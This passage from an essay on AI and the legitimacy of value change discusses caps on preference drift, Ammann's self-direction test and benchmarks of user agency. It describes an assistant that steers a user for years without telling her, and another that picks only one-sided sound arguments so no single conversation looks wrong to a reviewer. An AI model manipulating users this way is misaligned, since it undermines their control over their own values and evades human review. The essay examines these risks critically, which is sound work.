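They cap both this distance at every moment and its sum over the whole period. The second cap can rule out even a small change if it lasts. If an AI permanently shifts the nurse's priorities by half a point, the sum reaches 30 after 60 months and keeps growing. A cap of 20 on the sum would forbid this change even if she were delighted with it. A shift of five points for three months would add up to only 15 and be allowed, though the first cap might still rule it out.

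Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences involve addiction, violence or discrimination. The same difficulty applies to Nussbaum's villagers, because leaving their preferences alone would have preserved the effects of deprivation. Designers who use a baseline have therefore already decided which influences to treat as normal.

It can be hard even to tell whether someone's values have changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people whose moral judgements varied over time, and argues that an AI should respond differently to a considered change of mind than to random inconsistency. If the nurse gives bedtime a lower priority after a bad week, an assistant that immediately updates its picture of her may reinforce a passing mood.

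### Legitimate and illegitimate change

If we can't distinguish Bob from Diana by the scores, perhaps we can by how their values changed. The AI researcher Nora Ammann takes this approach in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. She argues that human values are malleable, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems increasingly affect which ones happen. An AI should therefore avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

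Ammann's tentative test is how far people direct the change themselves, and whether they can slow, stop or reverse it. In one of her examples, a man who finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something keeps going to concerts until he loves it. In another, a woman comes to love jazz because a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure on her. Both end up with the same taste, so the taste can't be what is wrong with the second case. Ammann considers it a borderline case when a recommendation system gradually turns someone into a jazz fan, and she doesn't claim that self-direction is the only thing that matters.

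The test works fairly well in the nurse's case. If she suspects that her guilt about work is excessive and asks an AI to help her think it through, she can direct the change. If the AI steers her for years without telling her, she can't stop it because she doesn't know it is happening.

Honest moral argument is harder to judge. Suppose the nurse's brother eats bacon every morning and has told his AI assistant that he sees nothing wrong with it. When he asks for a recipe, the AI provides one, then accurately describes how most pigs live and asks whether he would accept that life for his dog. He is annoyed, but he checks the facts and they are true. Within a few months he has stopped eating pork and has come to care about animal suffering.

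This looks mixed by Ammann's test. He didn't ask for the argument, but he could have closed the conversation at any point. He can still buy bacon tomorrow, although he can't unlearn what he now knows. If a legitimate change had to begin with the person's own request, most moral reform would fail the test. Few of the people who saw the abolitionists' diagram of a slave ship had asked to see it. So it seems better to give more weight to his ability to examine and reject the argument than to who started the conversation.

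Existing ways of grading AI are stricter. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for how well assistants support their users' control over their own lives, deducts three points from an AI that uses unsolicited counterarguments to steer someone away from a stated value, and five for direct pressure. This may be a reasonable rule for a product with hundreds of millions of users, most of whom came for help with something else. But it is too broad as a definition of illegitimate influence, because it would also cover a friend who made the same arguments.

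*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which sorts real conversations with AI by how they might disempower people, looks instead for changes that don't reflect a user's "authentic values". One sign is that the user adopts an AI's confident moral verdict without thinking critically about it. The brother did think about it, so he probably passes this test. But he loved his dog and also loved eating bacon, so it is unclear which of his values were authentic beforehand.

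*New circumstances, new values?* describes a further problem that a very persuasive AI creates. People see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation, but most object to brainwashing. If an AI could rewrite someone's goals in such a conversation, the conversation would also be brainwashing. The brother could be free to leave or disagree, and the AI might still have known in advance that he would do neither.

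One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the AI could have persuaded him just as easily of the opposite. If it could, his agreement is evidence of the AI's skill at persuasion and says very little about pigs. If he would have spotted a bad argument, his new view depends on the reasons he heard. Researchers could measure this by assigning an AI random sides to argue. The existing results are not reassuring, since false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

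Even an AI that uses only good arguments can choose which ones people hear. If it counts only human well-being, it has no reason to mention the pigs, because the brother was happier before he knew. But it has a reason to give the nurse every sound argument for worrying less about bedtime and none of the equally sound arguments against. She could examine and reject each argument she heard, and a reviewer who read any single conversation would find nothing wrong with it. A test of legitimacy would have to cover several years of conversations, including the arguments the AI left out.

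Alerus's AI would have no reason to hold itself to such a test, because its only goal is well-being. Its designers would have to impose the test as a separate limit and accept that people might sometimes be less satisfied as a result.
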